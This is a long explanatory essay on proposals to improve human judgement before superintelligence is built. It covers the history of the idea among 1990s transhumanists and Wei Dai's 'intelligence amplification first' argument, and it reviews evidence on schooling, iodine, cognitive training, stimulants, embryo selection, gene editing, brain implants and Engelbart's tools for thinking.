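# Intelligence amplification, collaborative filtering and idea futures as preparation for superintelligence

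## What was proposed, and by whom

Intelligence amplification, collaborative filtering and idea futures are three methods for helping people better judge what is true and what to do about it. Intelligence amplification means raising someone's effective mental ability, either by changing the person (with a drug, for instance) or by providing better tools. Collaborative filtering means choosing what to show one person based on other people's ratings or behaviour. In idea futures, now generally called prediction markets, people openly trade bets on disputed questions, and the price of a bet serves as a public estimate of the answer. In the 1990s a small circle of transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, began to recommend these methods together. Some writers later went further and argued that humanity should improve its judgement before anyone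 builds a superintelligence.

In one paragraph of *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that transhumanists want to be in "a better position to make wise choices" about where humanity is going. For groups, he listed scientific research, public debate, open discussion of the future, information markets (also called idea futures) and collaborative filtering. For individuals, he listed education, critical thinking, open-mindedness, study techniques, information technology and "perhaps" drugs that improve memory or attention and other enhancement technologies. He also recommended more democracy and a stronger rule of law between nations so that people could carry out what they decide.

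Most of these proposals are old, and hardly anyone would object to them. The newer ones are idea futures markets and collaborative filtering, the only ones with footnotes in that passage. One footnote cites Robin Hanson's 1995 article "Could Gambling Save Science?", and the other cites Alexander Chislenko's 1997 essay on automated collaborative filtering.

Bostrom's worry about existential risk helps explain the list. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. He called safety from such outcomes the one nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project. But in the same paper he also wanted progress to be as fast as possible, other things being equal, because about 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hoped for. He did not say how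 to weigh caution against speed.

### The Extropian circle

The two footnotes lead back to the Extropians, a transhumanist group with a journal, a mailing list and a series of conferences. Max More edited the journal, *Extropy*, and its masthead listed artificial intelligence, smart drugs, "intelligence increase technologies" and free markets together as themes. In the early 1990s the journal printed an article by Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University. In *Idea Futures*, Hanson complained that newspapers, academic journals, government agencies and opinion polls all claim to report what experts think, but the people who supply the opinions have poor incentives. They are rewarded for sounding confident and original and for promoting ideas that are popular now, while people whom later evidence proves right may get nothing.

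Robin Hanson proposed idea futures, which let people bet on whether a claim will prove true. For example, a coupon might pay $1 if someone lands on Mars by 2020. If it trades at 23 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 23%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy, which pushes the price up.

Chislenko was a software developer who wrote essays about the future of information and posted often to the Extropians' list. In May 1999, in a message headed *Re: POLL, and collaborative filtering*, Chislenko (1999) described his own project, Newsfilter. It was open-source and web-based. His employer, Intelligenesis Corp., was paying for it, and a Russian team was writing the code. He wrote that he had originally hoped the extropians would build such filters themselves, instead of "hoping that somebody else sometime will".

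Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, seems to have been the first to set the two men's ideas side by side as parts of one programme. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, described several strands of transhumanist activity, and one of them was the attempt to make human society a better "epistemic community", meaning a body of people who find things out together. His examples were Hanson's idea futures, which he called simple but brilliant, Chislenko's filtering, which he hoped would screen out nonsense, and a program for annotating web pages. (The essay bears the date April 1997, but Bostrom revised it that October and again in 1998. He mentions seeing the annotation program at Extro3, a conference held in the summer of 1997, so at least part of the passage came in with a revision.)

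A year later, in *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) repeated the programme and complained that idea futures existed only as an experiment, the Foresight Exchange, where people staked "credibility points". He thought the benefits would not arrive until someone created a real-money market as well integrated into the economy as a stock exchange, and he named anti-gambling laws as one obstacle.

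The circle also tried its tools on its own work. Bostrom (1999) announced the Transhumanist FAQ that February in *The FAQ is completed!*. The FAQ had more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors, and Bostrom asked readers to attach criticisms to particular passages with CritLink, a web annotation tool. Among many other topics, the FAQ covers which technologies should come first.

### Where "intelligence amplification" comes in

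The phrase "idea futures" recurs in Bostrom's early essays. "Intelligence amplification" came to the circle from another source, where it had a more ambitious meaning. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) used it for a path to superhuman intelligence that does not start from a freestanding artificial intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, argued that any improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, amplification was already under way, mostly without the developers noticing. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

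Vinge suggested practical projects: opening chess tournaments to teams of a human and a computer, building office networks that would make a group more effective than its members, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He guessed that this approach would be much easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

Others used the phrase more modestly. Anders Sandberg, an active member of the circle, kept an online directory whose *Transhuman Page* on the subject links to material on mnemonics, creativity techniques, time management and decision-making tools. A companion page, *Information Management*, lists Chislenko's filtering essay next to the Foresight Institute's work on social software for "the evolution of knowledge".

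In August 1998 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list draft answers for the FAQ. One of them, *FAQ: superintelligence* (Bostrom, 1998), lists information filtering, wearable computers and smart drugs as means by which transhumanists hoped to *become* superintelligences, step by step. In his essays of the same period, however, filtering is a way for ordinary people to argue better. If amplification is how superintelligence arrives, people can't also finish it beforehand, unless they have a way to stop partway.

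Bostrom's definition of superintelligence changed slightly over the years. In 1997 he required a system to drastically outperform the best living humans in every way, including wisdom and social skills. His later and more familiar definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither definition requires a computer, so an enhanced brain would qualify, as would a good enough network of people and machines.

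### Two claims that are easy to run together

The preparation-first claim is that people should acquire better judgement before they build superintelligence, not only that better judgement is worth pursuing.

Bostrom's paper of 2003 supports only the view that better judgement is worth pursuing. In fact it fits rather badly with preparation first, because Bostrom counted artificial intelligence among the aids to wisdom, "especially if and when it reaches human equivalence or greater". His table of transhumanist values puts individual improvement, collective improvement and the development of machine intelligence together under "Getting smarter". Someone who expects advanced AI to supply much of the wisdom has little reason to wait for the wisdom before building the AI. (There is a middle position, in which people use AI systems of modest ability to prepare for stronger ones, but Bostrom did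 not draw that line in the paper.)

The draft FAQ comes closer to proposing that humanity raise its general competence first and hold back AI until then, but it calls only for foresight about one subject. Bostrom wrote there that people need to think hard about superintelligence "now, before the actual developments occur", and that economists, philosophers, legislators and many others would have to pool what they know. Vinge was even further from proposing a delay. He wrote that he was "not proposing that AI research be ignored or less funded", and he expected work on AI and work on amplification to advance each other.

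The earliest explicit argument for pursuing intelligence amplification (IA) before AI may be *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by Wei Dai, a programmer whom Bostrom had thanked in the 1997 essay. Dai was certainly not the first person to hold the view. In the discussion under the post, he reported that Justin Shovelain had recently and independently circulated a draft arguing for "IA first", and that most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. In an earlier book chapter, quoted in the same discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the "unquestioned assumption" that enhancing humans is easier and safer than building a well-behaved AI, so other people must already have held that idea for some time.

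Dai's argument is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. (Writers of that period usually spoke of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would serve human values.) Dai argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have next to no chance of building a friendly superintelligence. Humans look just barely clever enough to build an unfriendly one. It would be a surprising coincidence if the two thresholds were the same, and the friendly kind is presumably harder to build. People at the present level of ability who attempt it are therefore likely to fail, and quite likely to produce something dangerous or help others do so. Dai concluded that it would be better to invest in known ways to increase the number of geniuses, such as cloning and embryo selection, and to try to delay all significant AI projects until the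 resulting children have grown up and can take over the research.

He offered this as an intuition, and said that the available tools for handling such uncertainty allowed little more. Dai supposed that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI first rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases, because people of low ability can't build anything dangerous and people of very high ability avoid the mistake. If that is right, a small improvement in ability could increase the risk for a group still on the rising side of the curve.

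Dai's remedy was also far narrower than Bostrom's list. He wanted smarter researchers, through reproduction technology, drugs, surgery or the copying of brains into software. His case did not include betting markets or filters. The broad preparation-first claim, which covers public debate and institutions as well as individual brains, combines Dai's order of events with the methods of the Extropians of the 1990s. An argument for having a thousand people of von Neumann's ability when someone is designing a superintelligence does not automatically apply to having a well-run prediction market, which is a very different resource.

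### What has to be true

The broad form works only if four conditions hold: a method improves judgement, institutions act on the better judgement, the gain affects how people build superintelligence, and it arrives in time. Someone who thinks merely that better judgement is worth having needs only the first two conditions, and for a private individual the first may be enough.

If each of the four requirements has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is invented for illustration, and real gains come in degrees, but a person can still be fairly hopeful about each step and doubt the plan as a whole.

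The early enthusiasts had little evidence that the methods work. In another FAQ draft, *Practicalities and the Transhumanist Program*, Bostrom put advanced collaborative filtering on the internet among the near-future developments "that nobody really doubts will happen". Nine months later, Chislenko went through the filtering programs he knew from one list and found them defunct, obscure, not collaborative, or converted to some other purpose. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested that collaborative filtering might kill off the marketing industry by letting customers find products for themselves. That would be a large social change, but a filter can succeed commercially by matching people with things they like without helping them find out what is true.

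The fictional example Hanson used to explain his market shows how institutions might fail to act. A graduate student's neglected physics idea trades at odds of about 15%, and a senator asks why no laboratory is pursuing it. The funding agencies prod the student's university into betting against him instead of commissioning an experiment. The odds fall to 2%, and the senator stops asking. The market eventually corrects the odds, when speculators hire people to check the calculation and a later experiment proves the student right, but this takes years. Vinge had a similar worry about software for group decisions. He aimed his suggestion at working teams because he thought that in a political meeting the software would simply strengthen whoever wrote the rules.

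Better judgement should help with building superintelligence if the danger comes from ignorance, but it may not if the danger comes from competition. Vinge thought competition was the problem. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, the economic and military advantages of automation would keep the work going, and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. One commenter on Dai's post raised a similar doubt about individuals, remarking that getting super-smart people to care about reducing AI risk is itself an alignment problem, since they might choose to speed AI up. Dai replied that he expected the opposite, because the danger would be more obvious to cleverer people and the extra work of building a safe system would seem smaller to them.

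The early forecasts left a few decades to prepare. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In 1997, Bostrom put the odds of superintelligence by 2037 at better than even. Dai's plan needs a generation of children to be born, grow up and train as researchers, which would leave little time to spare on either forecast, even with a start in the 1990s. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a recent essay on human intelligence amplification, assumes a substantial chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, within ten years, and also a substantial chance that it is still many decades away. A method that needs 25 years to produce results would be ready in time only in the second case.

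## Schooling, drugs, genetic selection and brain implants

Most of the methods that clearly raise intelligence work on children, who then need about twenty more years to grow up and learn a profession. Drugs and training work on adults within hours or weeks, but their effects are small or narrow. Researchers usually state the gains in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

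### Schooling and iodine

People with more education do better on intelligence tests, but that could be because clever children stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled only studies that tried to separate this from the effect of education itself. From 142 estimates in 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, they concluded that an extra year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points, depending heavily on how researchers measure the effect.

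Some researchers compare adults with different amounts of education, adjusting for the adults' scores on an intelligence test they took when young. These studies find an average gain of 1.20 IQ points per year of education. Other researchers study changes in the law. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but its municipalities made the change at different times, so researchers could compare the military entrance tests of young men who differed mainly in how long the law had kept them in school. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points a year, while the average across all studies of such changes is 2.06. Studies of the birthday cutoff for starting school give the largest average, 5.23 points. Children born just before and just after the cutoff are almost the same age but a grade apart, so researchers can estimate how much of the gap between grades comes from age and attribute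 the rest to schooling.

The figure of 5.23 is a poor guide to what schooling does for adults. The children were about ten when tested, and many of the tests covered reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that followed the children into adulthood. The law-change studies tested adults, at an average age of 48, and the gain showed no sign of fading with age.

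The estimate of 1.20 has a different problem. One test at the age of ten or so doesn't measure childhood intelligence accurately enough to adjust for it fully, so part of the head start that clever students had is mistaken for an effect of education. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on a British cohort tested at 10 and again at 34. They also had to correct in the other direction, because the adult test was a numeracy quiz too easy to tell the ablest people apart. Their estimate for higher education fell to 0.4 points a year, with the first two years contributing more than the later ones.

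More schooling therefore looks like a poor way to get Dai's super-able researchers. The law-change studies measure the effect on teenagers who would otherwise have left school as soon as the law allowed. Future researchers already stay in education well into their twenties, when the measured gain is smallest. Two points for early leavers might be worth having if the goal is a public that argues and decides better. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that tested whether gains from schooling later improve people's work or health, and most of the studies measured separate skills, not general intelligence.

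Iodine is the best-known nutritional case. The thyroid gland needs it to make hormones that guide brain growth before birth and in early childhood. The review article *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* cites an older meta-analysis of 18 studies in which children with enough iodine scored 13.5 IQ points higher than children without it. That gap is as large as the gain from six years of schooling on the law-change estimate. However, districts short of iodine are often also remote and poor, so iodine may account for only part of the gap.

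Trials have found more modest benefits. *Diet and the Developing Brain*, a systematic review, covers four trials in iodine-deficient adolescents, in New Zealand, Malaysia, Bangladesh and Albania. Nonverbal IQ rose in three, although in some of these the groups may have differed from the start. In the fourth, the supplements probably failed to restore iodine levels. Memory and self-control did not improve in any of the four. Machamba, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on neurocognitive development on offspring*, found no significant gain in the children's mental development scores across four trials and four cohort studies, even though iodine ought to help more in pregnancy. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy*, an overview of meta-analyses, calls the trials inconclusive. Doctors can't ethically withhold iodine from severely deficient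 women, so modern trials mostly cover mothers whose children have less to gain. Iodine only repairs a shortage, so a country that already has enough can't raise scores by adding more.

### Training and drugs for adults

Working memory is the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. People with good working memory also tend to reason well, which suggested that training it might improve both. Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that people who practised a demanding memory game for up to 19 days got better at reasoning puzzles. The result led to much research and some commercial products, but it has not held up well. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications and found that people improved at memory tasks like those they had practised. They found no convincing improvement in reasoning,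 reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group also did some sort of training.

The likely explanation is that people learn tricks for the particular task, such as grouping digits into familiar chunks, which don't help with a puzzle that has no digits. The correlation between memory and reasoning that inspired the research doesn't guarantee that training one will improve the other, because practice on a memory game may not change whatever makes some people good at both.

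Teaching people about specific errors has worked better, perhaps because it doesn't require making anyone cleverer. For *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues ran two randomised experiments in which people either played an instructional computer game or watched a video, in a single session. The lessons covered six biases, including confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks) and anchoring (sticking too close to the first number one hears). The games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times.

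Those follow-up tests used questions like the ones in training, so people might have recognised them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, dealt with this by measuring the effect in secret. As part of their course, 290 graduate students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some had already done the training and others were due to do it later, and nobody told them that the case had anything to do with it. Trained students were 29% less likely to choose the biased answer. The timetable, not a lottery, determined who trained first, and the researchers looked at only one decision. Even so, the training takes an afternoon and works on people who already hold responsible jobs, and no genetic method can do that. (Short courses for forecasters in prediction tournaments are a close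 relative.)

Drugs work nearly as quickly. Stimulants such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine increase the action of dopamine and noradrenaline, brain chemicals that affect attention and motivation. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, keeps people awake and also acts partly through dopamine. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults who had slept normally. Modafinil improved performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate improved it by 0.21 on average, and by about 0.4 on recall and sustained attention. They found no meaningful benefit from amphetamine. On an IQ scale, the average improvements would equal about 2 and 3 points, though they are not gains in IQ and would disappear when the drug wore off.

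Drugs may also make people try harder without thinking better. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. Participants had to pack a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit, which gets difficult quickly because the number of combinations is huge. On the drugs, they spent more time and made more moves but chose them less well, and people who did better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average.

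The supplement creatine has also had disappointing results. *SRG 4*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if creatine gave normal people 3 extra IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) later gave creatine to 123 people for six weeks and found a small effect at most.

### Choosing among embryos

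In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of many thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation. This replaces a random choice among possible siblings with an informed one, without changing any genes.

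The expected gain is the product of two numbers:

*expected gain = e(n) × s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among siblings, in IQ points, and *e(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. To find *e(n)*, note that for the highest draw to equal *x*, one of the *n* draws must land on *x* and the other *n* − 1 must fall below it. The probability density for that is *n φ(x) Φ(x)*ⁿ⁻¹, where *φ* is the normal density and *Φ* is the probability of a draw below *x*. Averaging *x* over this density gives 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The second number can stand outside because stretching a distribution stretches its expected maximum by the same factor. (The formula also assumes an honest predictor, meaning that embryos it ranks 2 points above their siblings really do turn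 out 2 points higher on average.)

If the predictor were perfect, *s* would be the whole genetic spread among siblings. The variance of IQ in the population is 15², or 225. If genes account for half of that, the genetic variance is 112.5. Only half of this appears among children of the same parents, so *s* is the square root of 56.25, or 7.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom used this value in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and found that picking the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points. The formula gives the same answer, 1.54 × 7.5.

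Real predictors capture only part of the variance, and the gain is proportional to the square root of the fraction they capture. If a predictor captures a tenth of the variance, its predicted scores have a spread of 7.5 × √0.1, or about 2.4 points. Picking the best of ten embryos then gains about 3.6 points, which is still nearly a third of what a perfect predictor would give. Going from ten embryos to a thousand would only about double the gain.

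The gain from embryo selection depends on how well genetic scores predict intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, used genetic data from 2016 and 2017. A later sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, used studies of siblings and allowed for the best score that anyone could ever build from common genetic variants. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, published in 2025 by researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, tests the company's own score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. The gains from choosing among ten embryos are as follows:

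| Predictor | Expected gain from ten embryos (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of genetic differences, Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 |
| Best possible score from common variants, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 |
| Best score available in 2016, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | about 3 |
| Best possible score judged from siblings, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 6 |
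| Herasight's score, on test results | 5.8 |
| Herasight's score, corrected for errors in the test | 7.3 |

The last two rows apply the formula to Herasight's results. Between siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on the test, or 0.448 after the correction. The score varies about 0.71 times as much among siblings as in the population, so the uncorrected gain is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.355 × 15.

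Herasight and the sceptic nearly agree on the raw test results. Most of the difference between their figures comes from correcting for luck in the test. The test, from the UK Biobank, has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results and makes any real link between genes and ability look weaker. The correction is reasonable for parents who care about their child's ability rather than a score on a short quiz. A more serious concern is that Herasight has kept the full formula for its score secret, so nobody outside the company can check the headline accuracy.

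Researchers also disagree about how much less accurately a score predicts differences between siblings than between strangers. Parents pass on books, money and expectations as well as genes, and a score built by comparing strangers reflects some of both. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so only the genetic part helps to choose between them. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60% weaker within families. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) also reported a larger loss than Herasight, whose score lost only about 12%. If Herasight's score lost 60%, the gain from ten embryos would be 2.7 points instead of 5.8. The company plausibly attributes its smaller loss to leaving years of education out of the data it used to build the score, since genetic predictions of education are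 especially likely to reflect the family's circumstances. But other groups need to test the score before anyone relies on the 5.8-point figure.

Ten embryos is also optimistic. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the median in IVF at around five, which reduces every gain in the table by about a quarter. Some of the best embryos then fail to survive freezing or to implant. With the 2016 score and real patients' egg counts and losses, the author's model gave gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. To put even the higher estimates in proportion, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that the same person's test score differs by an average of 8 points between two tests a month apart.

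The researchers tested these scores on living people, most of them adults. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics*, a review, warns that a score's accuracy may change with the environment, and that selecting for one trait can change others. Clinicians remain cautious about polygenic screening even for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, does not support using the screening on its own in routine care, partly because nobody yet knows the long-term effects on children's health.

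In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 embryo selection service that covers IQ as well as disease risks. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Genomic Prediction and Herasight also rank embryos by overall health. Herasight says most customers' children will gain one to four years of healthy life.

Embryo selection would have a tiny effect on a whole country for a long time. In the United States, roughly one baby in forty is born through IVF. If each of these babies gained 5 IQ points, the national average would rise by about an eighth of a point, and those children would start their careers in the late 2040s. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected in 2014 that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

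### Repeating the selection, and editing genes

Shulman and Bostrom were more excited about iterated embryo selection, which combines selection with another technology. If scientists could turn embryonic stem cells into sperm and eggs, they could breed several generations in a laboratory before anyone gave birth. They would select the best embryos, grow sperm and eggs from them, cross these to make new embryos and repeat, with each round taking perhaps six months. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds, choosing one embryo in ten each time, would add at most just under 65 IQ points. A population of such people would be cleverer than almost anyone who has ever lived, which makes this the only form of selection powerful enough for Dai's plan.

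The missing step is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but nobody has done it in humans. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs by a different method, moving the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs. They fertilised 82 of these eggs. Most of the embryos stopped growing early, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection* cites a forecast that the first birth from stem-cell sperm or eggs will come in the mid-2030s. Even if laboratories could complete the whole cycle by then, the resulting children would not reach adulthood until the mid-2050s.

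The method has other drawbacks. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first optimised embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million, and notes that they might be only distantly related to the parents who raise them. Crossing the original donors' cells back in would restore the family connection but undo much of the gain. Nobody knows what would happen to people many standard deviations beyond the normal range, because the predictors come from ordinary populations.

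Gene editing would avoid the wait for several generations by rewriting the DNA of one embryo. It works well for diseases with a single known cause. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct one faulty letter in the DNA of his liver cells. Editing for intelligence is much harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants and researchers usually don't know which ones are causes and which just sit near a cause on the chromosome. Rietveld and colleagues (2014) found that each copy of the variants they identified was associated with a difference of about 0.3 IQ points. At that rate, matching the gain from a perfect choice among ten embryos would take nearly forty correct changes to a single embryo's DNA, each with some risk of damaging it elsewhere.

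Embryo editing is illegal in many countries, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after announcing the first edited babies in 2018. Investors have since become interested again. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million in funding, was preparing research on edited embryos. The company says it aims to prevent inherited disease.

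### Brain implants

Implants could in principle help adults straight away, and Elon Musk has long presented his company Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. So far, implants have given disabled people back part of what they had lost. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could barely speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. A computer learned to turn the activity of his neurons into words, with 97.5% accuracy on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. He could hold conversations again at around 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 for healthy speakers.

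Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, controls a cursor by thinking about moving it. In 2024 the company measured his speed on a target-clicking task at 8 bits per second, while its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant has greatly increased Arbaugh's independence. At these speeds, though, a person with working hands would be slightly slower with the implant than with a mouse, and would need brain surgery to get it.

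Memory implants come closer to enhancement. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for treatment. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories, and identified the patterns that preceded correct answers on a memory test. When they played each patient's own patterns back through the electrodes, scores rose by about a third. But the patients often had poor memory, and nobody knows whether a healthy brain would benefit. The test also only required them to remember pictures for minutes or hours.

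Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that implants are unlikely to make healthy people much cleverer, and *SRG 4* summarizes his reasons. Surgery carries substantial health risks. Eyes, ears, hands and mouths already move information in and out of the brain well, and an implant would have to outperform them. A faster connection might not help much, because the brain would still have to make sense of what arrives. People also could not simply copy knowledge from one head to another, since each brain stores concepts in its own way. The experiments of the following decade fit this view quite well. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, even though their senses take in around a billion. If that is right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and a faster connection would not remove it.

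### Does a higher IQ mean better judgement?

Bostrom wanted humanity to make wise choices, but an IQ test measures only how well a person solves puzzles set by someone else. It does not measure whether the person looks for evidence against a favourite belief or notices that a plan has stopped working.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have collected much of the evidence that these abilities don't always go together. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) reports that American university students with high scores on the SAT, the college admission test, were just as prone to many classic biases, including anchoring, as those with lower scores. The same is true of myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and rules by whether they favour one's own side. In an experiment described by Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), American students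 had to say whether a country should ban an unusually dangerous foreign car. Far more of them favoured banning a German car in America than an American car in Germany, and the difference was as large among the cleverer students as among the others.

There is also good evidence that rational thinking is linked to cognitive ability. Stanovich, West and Toplak built a full test of rational thinking, presented in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), and overall scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, which is strong for psychology. The two findings are compatible if ability mainly helps people who already realise that they need to think carefully. People can see that a probability question in a test is a problem to solve, and clever people get it right more often. The students asked about foreign cars had no such cue, because each saw only one version of the question.

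Results on forecasting fall somewhere in between. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who predicted political events in a tournament that the American intelligence agencies sponsored. Those with higher scores on reasoning tests were more accurate, but so were those who were open-minded, knew more about politics and updated their forecasts often. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, report that ordinary volunteers in the tournament scored above about 70% of the population on intelligence tests and the very best forecasters above about 80%. Most of the volunteers were thus already fairly clever, and what set the best apart was mainly something else. The authors rate commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself as roughly three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. (Because few people of low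 ability took part, the tournament probably understates how much intelligence matters in the whole population.)

How much this weakens the case for amplification depends on the task. Ability helps with technical alignment research, which consists largely of hard, well-defined problems. *SRG 4* mentions a study of students in the top 1% for mathematical ability, in which the higher scorers still went on to do better in their careers, so the benefit apparently continues even at high levels of ability. Deciding whether to build a dangerous system also involves loyalty, ambition and unwelcome evidence, and an afternoon of training against confirmation bias would probably improve that decision more than a few points of IQ. Parents can't select embryos for wisdom, because nobody has measured it well enough in the hundreds of thousands of people needed to build a genetic score.

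### Who would benefit

The cheap methods tend to narrow differences between people. Iodine helps those who lack it, and longer compulsory schooling affects the children who would otherwise have left earliest. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention one study in which less advantaged children gained more from a year of school, but they note that the opposite is also possible.

Embryo selection would widen existing gaps, at least at first. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF. The benefit would also depend on ancestry, because most people in the genetic databases have European ancestors and predictions are less accurate for everyone else. The link between Herasight's score and ability was only 64% as strong among African American children, so a gain of 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos would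 fall to about 3.7.

These differences are small compared with the educational advantages money already buys. They might stay small, but they would grow if laboratories learned to make hundreds of eggs from a skin sample. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that gains of 15 to 30 points might then be possible, and that if today's IVF patients were the only people to use the method for intelligence, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. Unequal access does little harm to a plan like Dai's, which needs a limited number of exceptional researchers and could pay for them. It matters much more if the aim is to help the public make good decisions together, because people without access would have reason to distrust advice from those who had it.

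A government could pay for everyone, as some already do for IVF, but voters would have to agree. The entry on *Iterated embryo selection* collects surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

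## Tools for thinking, from hypertext to AI assistants

Better tools can also amplify intelligence, without the wait for a new generation of children to grow up. They help adults who already run governments and laboratories, often from the first day. But their value depends heavily on how people use them, and AI assistants, the most powerful of these tools so far, can mislead their users as well as help them.

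### Engelbart's framework

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out a theory of tools for thinking for the US Air Force in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He published a shorter version as *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963).

Engelbart argued that people always rely on four kinds of aid when they tackle complicated problems: artefacts, such as pencils and computers; language, including the concepts they think with; methods for organising their work; and training in how to use all of these. Someone from a society without cars may have the same natural abilities as a city driver, but would have to learn in small steps how to drive through traffic. Engelbart therefore wanted to improve the whole system, which he called H-LAM/T (a human using language, artefacts and methodology, in which he is trained).

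A change to one part of the system can let people change the others. Engelbart imagined an electric typewriter with a pencil-shaped reading device. When the writer sweeps the device along a line of an old draft, the machine types that line into the new one. Besides saving some typing, this makes text easy to rearrange, so the writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, keep files that used to be too much trouble, and follow more complicated lines of thought. According to *The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994), Engelbart also demonstrated the reverse by tying a pencil to a brick and asking people to write with it.

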